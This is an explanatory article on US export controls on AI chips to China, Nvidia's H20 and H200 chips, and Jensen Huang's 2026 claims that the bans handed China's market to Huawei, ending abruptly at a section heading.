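# Jensen Huang's claim that US export bans gave China's AI chip market to Huawei

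## AI chips, US export controls and Nvidia's business in China before May 2026

In May 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, said in interviews with the broadcasters CNBC, Fox Business and CNA that Nvidia had lost the Chinese market for AI chips because of US export bans, and that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had filled the gap along with other Chinese firms. Export controls are government rules that forbid companies to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence. The United States has applied them to AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and has revised them several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. For most of that time Nvidia responded by designing new, weaker chips for its Chinese customers.

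### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Training the model (adjusting the weights) and running it (known as inference) both consist mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. An accelerator does many thousands of these steps at a time, far more than an ordinary processor. It can also work faster by using less precise numbers. A number stored in 8 bits takes half the space of one stored in 16, and Nvidia's recent chips perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

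A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, because it has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can multiply anything. AI accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all the weights.

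Some rough numbers show how much this matters. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a reference list kept by a semiconductor research firm. One pass through the weights then takes about 21 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The H200 does arithmetic at exactly the same speed but reads memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* sets out, and the ceiling rises to about 69. The two chips in fact contain the same processor die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, explains that the H100 has five stacks of HBM beside that die and the H200 six, of a more advanced kind. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times faster than the H100 at running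 a 70-billion-weight model, though in that comparison the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only 8. (The bigger memory is what makes room for the extra requests, so this is a real advantage, but it isn't a like-for-like race.)

Large models also need many chips working together. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them is a third important measure. US officials have regulated all three at some point.

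Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, software that Nvidia has built up since the 2000s. A company that moves to another maker's chips has to adapt and retune its code, which takes engineers' time and can leave the new chips running well below their rated speed. A rival chip with good specifications may therefore still find few buyers, and a customer that has already done this work might not return to Nvidia.

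Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese contract manufacturer, makes them. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, placed Huawei's Ascend 910B between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its H100 of 2022 in performance. SMIC made the 910B on a 7-nanometre process, one generation behind the process TSMC used for the H100. Several of China's big cloud companies were already buying the 910B in November 2023.

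### The rules of 2022 and 2023

Until 2018, US policy let American firms sell China a wide range of semiconductor products and services. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that this trade earned the firms revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities of its own. The US first imposed controls on particular Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, released the first controls on AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

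BIS argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and surveil its citizens. It also argued that China's policy of joining civilian and military research made it hard to tell harmless buyers from dangerous ones. The rule therefore covered all of China, and BIS would review most licence applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them by default. The rule also applied to chips made in Taiwan, because it extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology or software. It separately restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which affects Huawei more than Nvidia because it limits what SMIC can make.

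The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to reach 4,800. The A100 scored 4,992 on the second measure. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which kept the A100's computing speed but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no licence. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the A800's rate as 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also reduced the H100's data exchange rate and sold the result as the H800.

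The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route a year later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, dropped the link-speed condition, so reaching 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. This took the A800 and H800 off the market. BIS explained that it had learned of chips outside the old limits with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It also expected buyers to try wiring together larger numbers of small chips, so it added a second measure, performance density, to prevent that.

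The 2023 rule also addressed two ways around the controls that recur in the argument over Nvidia. One is diversion, or smuggling, in which chips reach a buyer or country they were not licensed for. To counter diversion, BIS extended the licence requirement to many other countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The other is remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country over a network. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were already doing this, but it only asked cloud providers and others for comments on the renting of computing power.

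An early version of Huang's argument appears in the comments that BIS printed with the rule. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls would leave a vacuum and that foreign products, "including those made in China", would fill it. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, and that it was keeping the rule as focused as it could. It did not estimate how fast Chinese firms might fill the vacuum.

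### How Nvidia designed the H20 to pass

The 2023 rule gave the 4,800 figure a name, total processing performance (TPP), and a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

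SemiAnalysis lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives 15,832. At 16 bits, the speed falls to 989 trillion and the product is 15,824, almost the same. The rule multiplies speed by bit length so that a company can't get under the export-control threshold by quoting its chip's speed in a different number format.

Nvidia's H200 page gives an 8-bit speed of 3,958, twice the SemiAnalysis figure. The higher speed applies only when the chip can skip part of the work because many of the weights are zero. The rule counts only "dense" arithmetic, with no skipping, so the H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

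| Chip | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.49 times | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |

*AI Chart Weekly 12 12 Chip Wars* (2025), a research note from the bank MUFG, lists the same TPP values, rounded to 15,800 for the H200 and 2,400 for the H20.

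The H20 is the chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. Like the H100 and H200 it belongs to Hopper, the generation that Nvidia launched in 2022. At first sight it looks oddly weak. Why stop at 2,368 when the limit is 4,800? The answer lies in performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. The 2023 rule in fact drew several lines:

- A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. So does one with a TPP of only 1,600 if its density is 5.92 or more.
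- Below that is a middle band, in which the exporter has to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for a possible objection. A data-centre chip falls into it with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Hopper's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a density of about 2.9. Its TPP is 32 points short of the 2,400 line and its density is a little short of the 3.2 line, so it missed the middle band on both counts and Nvidia could ship it with neither a licence nor a notice. Patel and his co-authors described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on the two measures. They published the details on 9 November 2023, eight days before the rule took effect, and reported that Nvidia already had samples. (The lower lines probably also explain a figure that can confuse readers. The Institute for Progress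 puts the H100 and H200 almost ten times over the TPP threshold, which is right for the 1,600 line and wrong for the 4,800 one.)

Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15 percent of the H100's. The rule did not limit memory and no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 and restored the link speed to 900 gigabytes per second. The H20 was poor for training large models but good for running them. Patel and colleagues estimated that it was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at language-model inference. That fits the memory calculation above, since the H20's 4.0 terabytes per second is 19 percent more than the H100's 3.35.

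### The H20 ban and its reversal in 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed the terms in a filing to the US securities regulator. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not restricted these features. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

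Nvidia had built the H20 for China and was left with stock and supply contracts that it could not use as planned. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Reuters, 15 April) that the company at first expected charges of $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) ultimately booked a $4.5 billion write-down in its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April.

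Before the bans, China supplied at least a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which includes sales of AI accelerators. In the April quarter, the company sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s out of $39.1 billion in data-centre revenue, or about 12 percent, even though the licence requirement took effect with more than two weeks of the quarter left. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 73 percent in a year, so China's share could have shrunk even if sales there held steady or rose.

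The ban lasted about three months. In July the administration said it would approve licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes the episode as a sign that chip controls had become linked to the US-China tariff dispute. That seems plausible, because the H20's specifications had not changed between April and July. Meanwhile, Chinese officials began discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

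### The H200 decision and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a full-strength Hopper chip with nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and that the US government would take 25 percent. The decision also covered AMD's MI325X, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, stayed barred, including the B30A, a reduced version intended for China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls it far more powerful than anything else American firms sell to China.

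Huawei's progress was part of the reason the White House reversed its position on H200 exports. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports that officials had reviewed Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips, before the decision. A White House spokesman spoke of keeping the "American tech stack" dominant. This is close to Huang's reasoning, so by the end of 2025 the administration at least partly agreed with him.

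The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The 4,800 threshold did not change, and the H200 still needs a licence. But for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The dense-only convention matters here, because Nvidia's advertised 8-bit speed would give the chip a TPP of 31,664, which is over the limit. The revision was the first of these rules to set a numerical limit on memory bandwidth.

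Sales to China carry heavy conditions, and military uses remain banned. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users. It may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an outside estimate of around 2 million H200s sold in the United States, which would put the limit at about a million. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries.

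An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment in the United States. The relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must pass through the country on its way to China. This lets the government collect its share, which PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, describes as a 25 percent tariff on the shipments. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's press release that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

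David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Trump had said more than two months earlier that it could.

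## What Huang said in May 2026

Nvidia still had no revenue from the H200 in China in May 2026, and interviewers asked Huang about it all month. On 4 May, on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, the CNBC anchor Becky Quick asked him whether China should have Nvidia's latest chips. He said no, according to the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026), a transcript of the event. He wanted the United States to have "the first, the most, and the best", and he wanted American companies to compete for customers everywhere. Quick had described his position as letting China buy the H200 so that it would keep relying on American suppliers, and he did not correct her. Huang therefore accepted that Chinese customers would get older chips than American ones, and when he complained about export bans later that month, he wasn't asking Washington to lift every limit.

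### The trip to Beijing

In mid-May Trump took a delegation of American executives to Beijing for a summit with Xi Jinping, and Huang joined at the last minute. The Miami Herald's *China will open its market to AI chips from US*, a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes speculation among investors and China hawks in Washington that his presence meant a breakthrough on chip sales. Huang publicly argued in Beijing that the two countries should cooperate in AI rather than compete, according to *From barbecue diplomacy to AI deals* (2026), the Singapore broadcaster CNA's account of his three-week tour of Asia.

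In the week of the summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had already approved H200 purchases by some Chinese companies, including the internet firms Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Chinese officials had not approved the purchases, as Nellis reported for Reuters on 18 May, and the summit did not change that.

Accounts of what the leaders discussed don't quite match. On the way home on 15 May, Trump said that the H200 "did come up" and that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to, they want to develop their own". A US trade representative, however, said that export controls on chips had not been part of the talks. Both statements could be true. The United States had already licensed the H200, so the remaining question was one of Chinese import policy: whether Beijing would let its companies buy the chip. Huang said he had not raised the H200 with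 Chinese officials.

### The interviews

On Monday 18 May, Huang told Bloomberg Television at a Dell conference in Las Vegas that "H200s are licensed to sell to China", the news agency AFP reported in TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss expects Chinese market to re-open ‘over time’* (2026). He said the Chinese government now had to decide "how much of their local market do they want to protect". "My sense is that over time the market will open," he added, but he gave no date. He treated Beijing as the obstacle more clearly in this interview than in any of his others that month.

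Nvidia published its quarterly results two days later. Revenue was $81.62 billion, up 85 percent from $44.06 billion a year earlier. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the US government had approved H200 licences but that Nvidia had earned nothing from them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026) quotes her as "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country". Nvidia therefore left sales of data-centre computing chips to China out of its forecast.

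Huang made his best-known remarks in an interview with CNBC's Sara Eisen after those results. Ground News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), a news aggregator page, dates CNBC's first report of the interview to the same day, 20 May. CNBC's article, which the Brazilian site Ubirata Online reposted, has the fullest wording. Huang called demand in China "quite large" and Huawei "very, very strong". He said Huawei had had a record year and other Chinese chip companies were "doing quite well, because we've evacuated that market". He added, "We've really largely conceded that market to them."

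Huang also told Eisen that he did not expect approvals and had told analysts and investors "to expect nothing". He had earlier valued the Chinese market at $50 billion. But he said Nvidia would be "more than delighted to serve the market", where it had worked for 30 years and still had many customers and partners.

Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business also interviewed him after the results. She put to him the argument that selling advanced chips helps China catch up with the United States, and the opposing argument that blocking sales only speeds up the growth of companies like Huawei. Huang told her she had summarised it well. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he said China "obviously has all the chips they need", which was "the reason why they don't need ours". He said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and was "now exporting their technology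 out to the rest of the world". He finished by saying that China had "more than ample" technology for its national security.

In an interview in Taipei that CNA showed on 25 May, Huang said that when export controls banned Nvidia from China, "it left a vacuum that the Chinese companies were able to fill". IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies* reports that he described Huawei and Chinese AI startups as having "record years" and growing "at an incredible pace". He expected China to become "everybody's greatest rival". He also said that Nvidia's technology was still more advanced in some areas and that the company was "not stepping back from China".

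On the day CNA showed the interview, Huawei gave Huang something new to respond to when it presented what it calls the Tau Scaling Law, a plan for improving chips without shrinking their transistors. Chipmakers normally shrink transistors to fit more of them on a chip, but the smallest sizes require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which Huawei cannot buy. Huawei proposes to stack a chip's circuits in two layers instead, so that signals travel a shorter distance. According to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jensen Huang Calls Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law a Breakthrough* (2026), heat is a serious problem in stacked chips and mass production remains uncertain. Huawei planned to use the method first in a phone processor due that autumn.

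Reporters in Taipei asked Huang about the plan on 28 May. He called it "a breakthrough for Huawei" and "a very good technology", but "no threat to TSMC". "TSMC and Taiwan have had this technology for 10 years," he said, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. CGTN disputes the comparison, describing TSMC's method as placing finished chips closer together and Huawei's as dividing a single chip's circuits between layers. If that is right, Huang was comparing two related but different techniques.

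### The claims in these remarks

Taken together, the interviews contain five claims, and each needs different evidence.

1. **Nvidia lost the Chinese market for AI chips.** Huang said "largely conceded", which is less than all of it. He gave a starting point in a later interview with the Associated Press. In *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026), the agency quotes him as saying that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" before the controls. A test has to compare that figure with Nvidia's share of new sales in 2026. Kress's forecast is useful here, but it covers only future sales of data-centre computing chips. Chinese companies can go on using the Nvidia chips they already own.

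2. **US export bans caused the loss.** Huang said this outright to CNA. To Eisen he said only that Nvidia had "evacuated" and "conceded" the market, words that would also suit a company that left by choice. The claim has to account for the situation in May 2026 as well as the original loss, because by then the United States had licensed the H200 and Nvidia was still selling none.

3. **Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers grew because Nvidia was gone.** That they grew is fairly easy to check. It is much harder to establish that they would have grown less with Nvidia in the market. A record year for Huawei doesn't settle even the easier point, since the company also sells phones and network equipment.

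4. **China has all the AI chips it needs.** Everything here depends on what "need" means. Chinese companies might have enough chips to run their present services and still have too few to train models as large as the leading American ones.

5. **Huawei now competes with American companies abroad.** Huang told Bartiromo that Huawei was exporting "their technology", and he didn't specify AI chips. Huawei has sold telecoms equipment around the world for decades, so evidence for this claim has to concern AI chips or the systems that contain them.

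Some of the claims could be true even if others are false. Nvidia could have lost the market because Beijing wanted the company out, in which case Huang would be right about the loss but wrong about its cause. Huawei could also have taken most of Nvidia's Chinese sales while China as a whole remained short of chips.

### Which remarks conflict

Much of what Huang said that seems to conflict with these claims is consistent with them. Nvidia can make more advanced chips than Huawei and still lose a market where it cannot sell them. It can also want to return to a market it has lost, although "conceded" sounds much more final than "not stepping back from China". Huang's prediction on 18 May that the market would eventually open is compatible with his telling investors on 20 May to expect nothing, because a company can leave a market out of its near-term forecasts and still expect to sell there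 one day.

Huang's remarks about chip stacking bear on whether Huawei can catch up with TSMC in manufacturing. They are in some tension with the picture of Huawei "flourishing", but they don't contradict it, because Huawei doesn't have to catch up with TSMC to win Chinese customers who can't buy the chips TSMC makes.

The phrase "all the chips they need" is harder to reconcile with Huang's other remarks. At about the same time, he recorded a conversation in Taipei with the American podcaster Lex Fridman, which came out in October 2026. Fridman had just visited several Chinese AI companies and said they had all told him they needed more computing power. Huang agreed. If these companies are short of computing power, China does not have all the chips it needs in the ordinary sense. In *黄仁勋谈中国 AI 公司*, an edited Chinese transcript on the financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), Huang adds that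 the shortage has in a way forced the companies to invent very efficient designs, and that they keep going under severe constraints.

Read broadly, Huang's Fox Business remark contradicts his statement to Eisen that Chinese demand was large and that Nvidia would be delighted to serve it, which suggests that he saw room for more chips. A narrower reading fits only part of what he said. He ended the Fox Business answer by talking about national security, so he may have meant that withholding Nvidia's chips does little to weaken China's military. A government could have ample chips for its armed forces while its private companies run short. But he also said that China didn't need Nvidia's chips because it had a sufficient supply, and the chips on offer were H200s for commercial buyers, under licences that forbid military use.

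He was also inconsistent about the cause of Nvidia's missing sales. He told Bloomberg that the H200 had its licences and that the decision lay with the Chinese government. He told Fox Business that China did not need Nvidia's chips. He told CNA that export controls had banned Nvidia and left a vacuum. These explanations plausibly fit together as a sequence in which US rules pushed Nvidia out, Chinese suppliers grew in its place, and Beijing then had less reason to let Nvidia back in. In that sequence, Washington is responsible for the start of Nvidia's absence and Beijing for its continuation, but the CNA remark leaves out Beijing's role.

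The audience and the question may explain some of the difference. On 18 May Huang had just returned from Beijing and still hoped for an import approval, so he had good reason to sound patient with the Chinese government. With Bartiromo, he was answering a question about American policy.

### How headlines changed the wording

Several headlines were firmer than Huang's remarks. He said, "My sense is that over time the market will open," which is a guess with no date. The Miami Herald's headline presented it as a prediction that China "will open its market". Bloomberg's own site, Bloomberg Law, used a milder headline, *Nvidia’s CEO Sees China Opening Market to AI Chips From US* (2026).

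Coverage of the CNBC interview lost some detail in the same way. Huang had just been talking about Huawei and the "local ecosystem of chip companies" when he said that Nvidia had conceded the market "to them". CNBC's opening sentence and the headline of eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), an article on a technology news site, named only Huawei as the beneficiary. eWeek also wrote that Huang had presented the shift as a direct consequence of Washington's limits. He did say that to CNA, but he mentioned neither Washington nor export controls in the sentences that CNBC quoted. CNBC made that link itself, explaining that Nvidia had been unable to sell in China since the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement "in April". It did not give the year, which was 2025, and the administration had since relaxed the requirement.

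Fox Business presented its interview as "a stark warning to Washington policymakers" and an "admission" that cutting China off had forced it into self-sufficiency. Huang's quoted answer is calmer. He agreed with Bartiromo's summary, praised Huawei and said that Trump wanted American companies to win around the world. He did not say that the controls had made China self-sufficient, although readers could easily infer it from "all the chips they need."

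Editors changed Huang's remark about chip stacking the most. He said that Taiwan had had the technology for ten years. PR Times' *Jensen Huang on Huawei's New Chip Tech* (2026), a translated news agency report, put "10 Years Ahead" in quotation marks in its headline. But a company that started ten years earlier is not necessarily ten years ahead, because a latecomer can learn from published work and experienced engineers, and may catch up faster. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia CEO* (2026), a Taiwanese broadcaster's report, extended the remark to a ten-year lead for Taiwan's whole chipmaking industry. Someone who took that headline literally would conclude that Huang thought little of Huawei, though he had called it very strong days earlier.

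The Associated Press's story of 29 June ran under headlines that assigned blame differently. ChinaTechNews, a trade site, used a headline in which US export controls "boost local chipmakers". ABC News published the story as *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), with a headline in which Huawei and its peers take the lead and the controls aren't mentioned. In the article itself, both governments play a part. Washington's controls first held up the H200, and by the time Trump agreed to its sale, Beijing had switched to promoting Chinese chips.

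## The case for selling Nvidia chips to China

Huang wants the United States to sell China good AI chips, though not the newest ones, and he argues that this would help America stay ahead. Much of his case consists of predictions about what Chinese companies will do if they can't buy from Nvidia. Some Trump administration officials and a few people outside the chip industry make a similar case.

### The argument step by step

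Nvidia makes the best AI chips, and an export ban shuts it out of what Huang calls the second-largest computing market in the world. Chinese companies still want to build AI, so they buy the best chips they can get, many of them from Huawei. These claims can be checked against sales figures.

Huawei then uses the money to improve. Designing a new accelerator costs roughly the same whether the company sells ten thousand or a million, so a large home market makes each generation easier to pay for. Huang told two House committees on 1 December 2026 that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Although Huawei's sales are a matter of fact, the share Nvidia would have won without a ban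 can only be estimated, because nobody can observe that market.

Meanwhile, Chinese developers leave CUDA. Huang says that half the world's AI developers are in China. They write their software for Nvidia's chips as long as they can get them, and otherwise have to tune it for Huawei's. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that this had already happened. That is a claim of fact, while the idea that they would stay with Huawei even if Nvidia came back is a forecast.

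The next step in the argument is entirely a forecast. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, which anyone can download and run. If they design these models around Huawei's chips, a company in India or Africa that wants to use the models will have a reason to buy the chips too. Huawei could then export a complete alternative to American chips, software and models.

The last step in the argument is that the United States loses revenue, influence and the standard on which the world builds AI. Nvidia had already lost revenue in China by 2026. The loss of influence is more speculative, and depends on the idea that a country dependent on American chips has to take Washington's wishes into account. The United States would lose the standard only if Huawei's exports succeeded. A ban could therefore cost Nvidia revenue and help Huawei without threatening American leadership outside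 China.

### How Huang's version changed

Huang made his best-known attack on the controls in May 2025, a month after Washington restricted the H20. "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," he told reporters at Computex, a technology show in Taipei. Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, also quotes him as saying the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". He said Chinese researchers would carry on regardless: "If they don't have enough Nvidia, they will use their own." He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 percent, down from 95 percent when President Biden took office.

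He made the same case to investors on an earnings call later that month, when he valued China's AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry". He said that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position". HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Warns U.S. Is ‘Nanoseconds Away’ From Losing The AI Race* quotes him as saying, also in 2025, that Washington had based its policy on the assumption that China could not make AI chips, and that this assumption was now "clearly wrong".

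By October 2025, Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero. "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea," he said, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. The remark omits that Beijing was by then discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips.

In December 2025, he coupled this complaint with a reassurance, telling reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", but that Nvidia should also offer China "the most competitive chips we can", according to The Next Web. He made both points together from then on, including in the May 2026 interviews.

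Huang made his most cautious case in a statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China on 1 December 2026. He had resigned in November and returned 11 days later, after he admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. (He told the committees that he had not believed she was a spy.) He accepted that national security should set boundaries on sales, but wrote that within those limits America is "stronger when US companies compete — and win", as quoted in *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press article reprinted by AsiaOne. He warned that the United States could "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", which he compared with "the same mistake we made with 5G", and no longer dwelt on the failure of past controls.

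The 5G comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the big American makers of network equipment were in trouble long before Washington put Huawei under export controls in 2019. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola agreed to sell most of its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2010. Huang had told Patel in April that policies like export controls had pushed America's telecoms industry out of most of the world. The history is evidence that a country can lose an industry and later regret it, but not that export controls cause the loss.

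Two days after the House statement, Huang left Huawei out of his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He still said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and added that the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

### The interview with Dwarkesh Patel

Patel (not the Patel who wrote about the H20 for SemiAnalysis) questioned Huang about China for more than half an hour. Patel said he didn't know what he thought about chip sales and would play devil's advocate.

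Patel began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American AI company Anthropic had announced a few days earlier. It had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic was withholding it from the public while companies fixed them. Patel argued that an American company had built such a model first because American companies have more computing power, and he cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much. He said every chip sold to China would help a Chinese company build such a model sooner and then run more copies of it.

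Huang replied that China had already passed that point. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, which China had in abundance. He argued that Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because China has plenty of electricity and empty data centres. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. He also described 7-nanometre chips as "essentially Hopper", which overstates Huawei's manufacturing ability, since TSMC made Hopper on a process one generation ahead.

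Later, Patel said he was hearing both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better and that China would do the same AI work without Nvidia. He asked how both could be true. Huang answered that buyers who lack a better choice take the only one they have. Patel replied that if Nvidia's chips are better, they provide more computing power, which means better models. Huang first said that "better" meant easier to program, then conceded the point: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" In return, he said, the United States would keep Chinese developers on American technology, and their models would run best on it wherever the models spread.

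Huang is right that the two claims are consistent. A customer can prefer Nvidia and still manage with Huawei. But the exchange exposes something that both sides of the debate need to know, which is how many of the chips Nvidia sells would replace Chinese ones and how many would come on top of them. Suppose Nvidia sells N chips to China, and a fraction d of that computing power would otherwise have come from Chinese chipmakers. Then:

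Computing power added to China = (1 − d) × N

Orders taken from Chinese chipmakers = d × N

Suppose Nvidia sells China a million H200s, roughly the estimated limit under the January 2026 rule. If 90% of that computing power replaces chips that buyers would otherwise have ordered from Huawei and its Chinese rivals, China gains only 100,000 H200s' worth of computing power, and the Chinese chipmakers lose 900,000 H200s' worth of orders. That is a good trade by Huang's reasoning. If only 10% does, China gains 900,000 H200s' worth of computing power and the chipmakers lose 100,000 H200s' worth of orders, so the United States has greatly strengthened Chinese AI companies while barely hurting Huawei.

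Huang therefore needs d to be high. When Patel asked why he thought Huawei would replace Nvidia's chips so completely, he pointed to the size of China's chip industry, but size alone isn't enough to make d high. Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of the H200's, so replacing 900,000 H200s would take 1.8 to 2.7 million 910Cs. If Huawei already sells every chip it can get made, it would lose few orders when Nvidia returned, and d would be close to zero. Huang's best reply is that guaranteed demand leads companies to build factories, so d should rise over time. This makes a ban look better over two years than over ten, and the two men had different periods in mind. Patel kept coming back to "these few critical years" in which AI would gain dangerous abilities, while Huang talked about winning the technology race in the long term.

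Patel also asked Huang whether, benefits aside, extra computing power for China was a potential downside. Huang responded by describing the potential downside of leaving the market. Earlier he had agreed that it would be "not good" if a Chinese company found the flaws in American software first, even if it used Nvidia's chips. He proposed keeping the United States ahead and having American and Chinese researchers agree on what AI should not be used for. Such talks might well help, but they aren't a reason to sell chips, because the two governments could hold them with or without a ban.

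Patel asked why anyone outside China would choose Huawei's 7-nanometre chips once Nvidia had moved to 1.6 nanometres. Huang replied that Blackwell was 50 times better than Hopper overall, but that better transistors had contributed a gain of only about 75 percent, with the rest coming from design and software. This is a fair argument that manufacturing doesn't decide everything, but Nvidia achieved that 50-fold gain, and Huawei would have to match it. Cheap electricity may explain why Chinese companies can accept inefficient chips at home, but customers in countries short of power have good reason to avoid them.

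Patel also doubted the lock-in, noting that China bought Teslas and iPhones for years and still built its own strong car and phone industries. Huang replied, "We are not a car." He argued that drivers can easily change brands, whereas software ties developers to a type of chip, as it has with the x86 processors in most PCs. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Huang said that this takes a lot of work. Both are probably right, since a large, skilled company can switch if it has a strong enough reason. A ban gives Chinese companies such a reason, as does their government's preference for Chinese chips.

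### The five-layer cake

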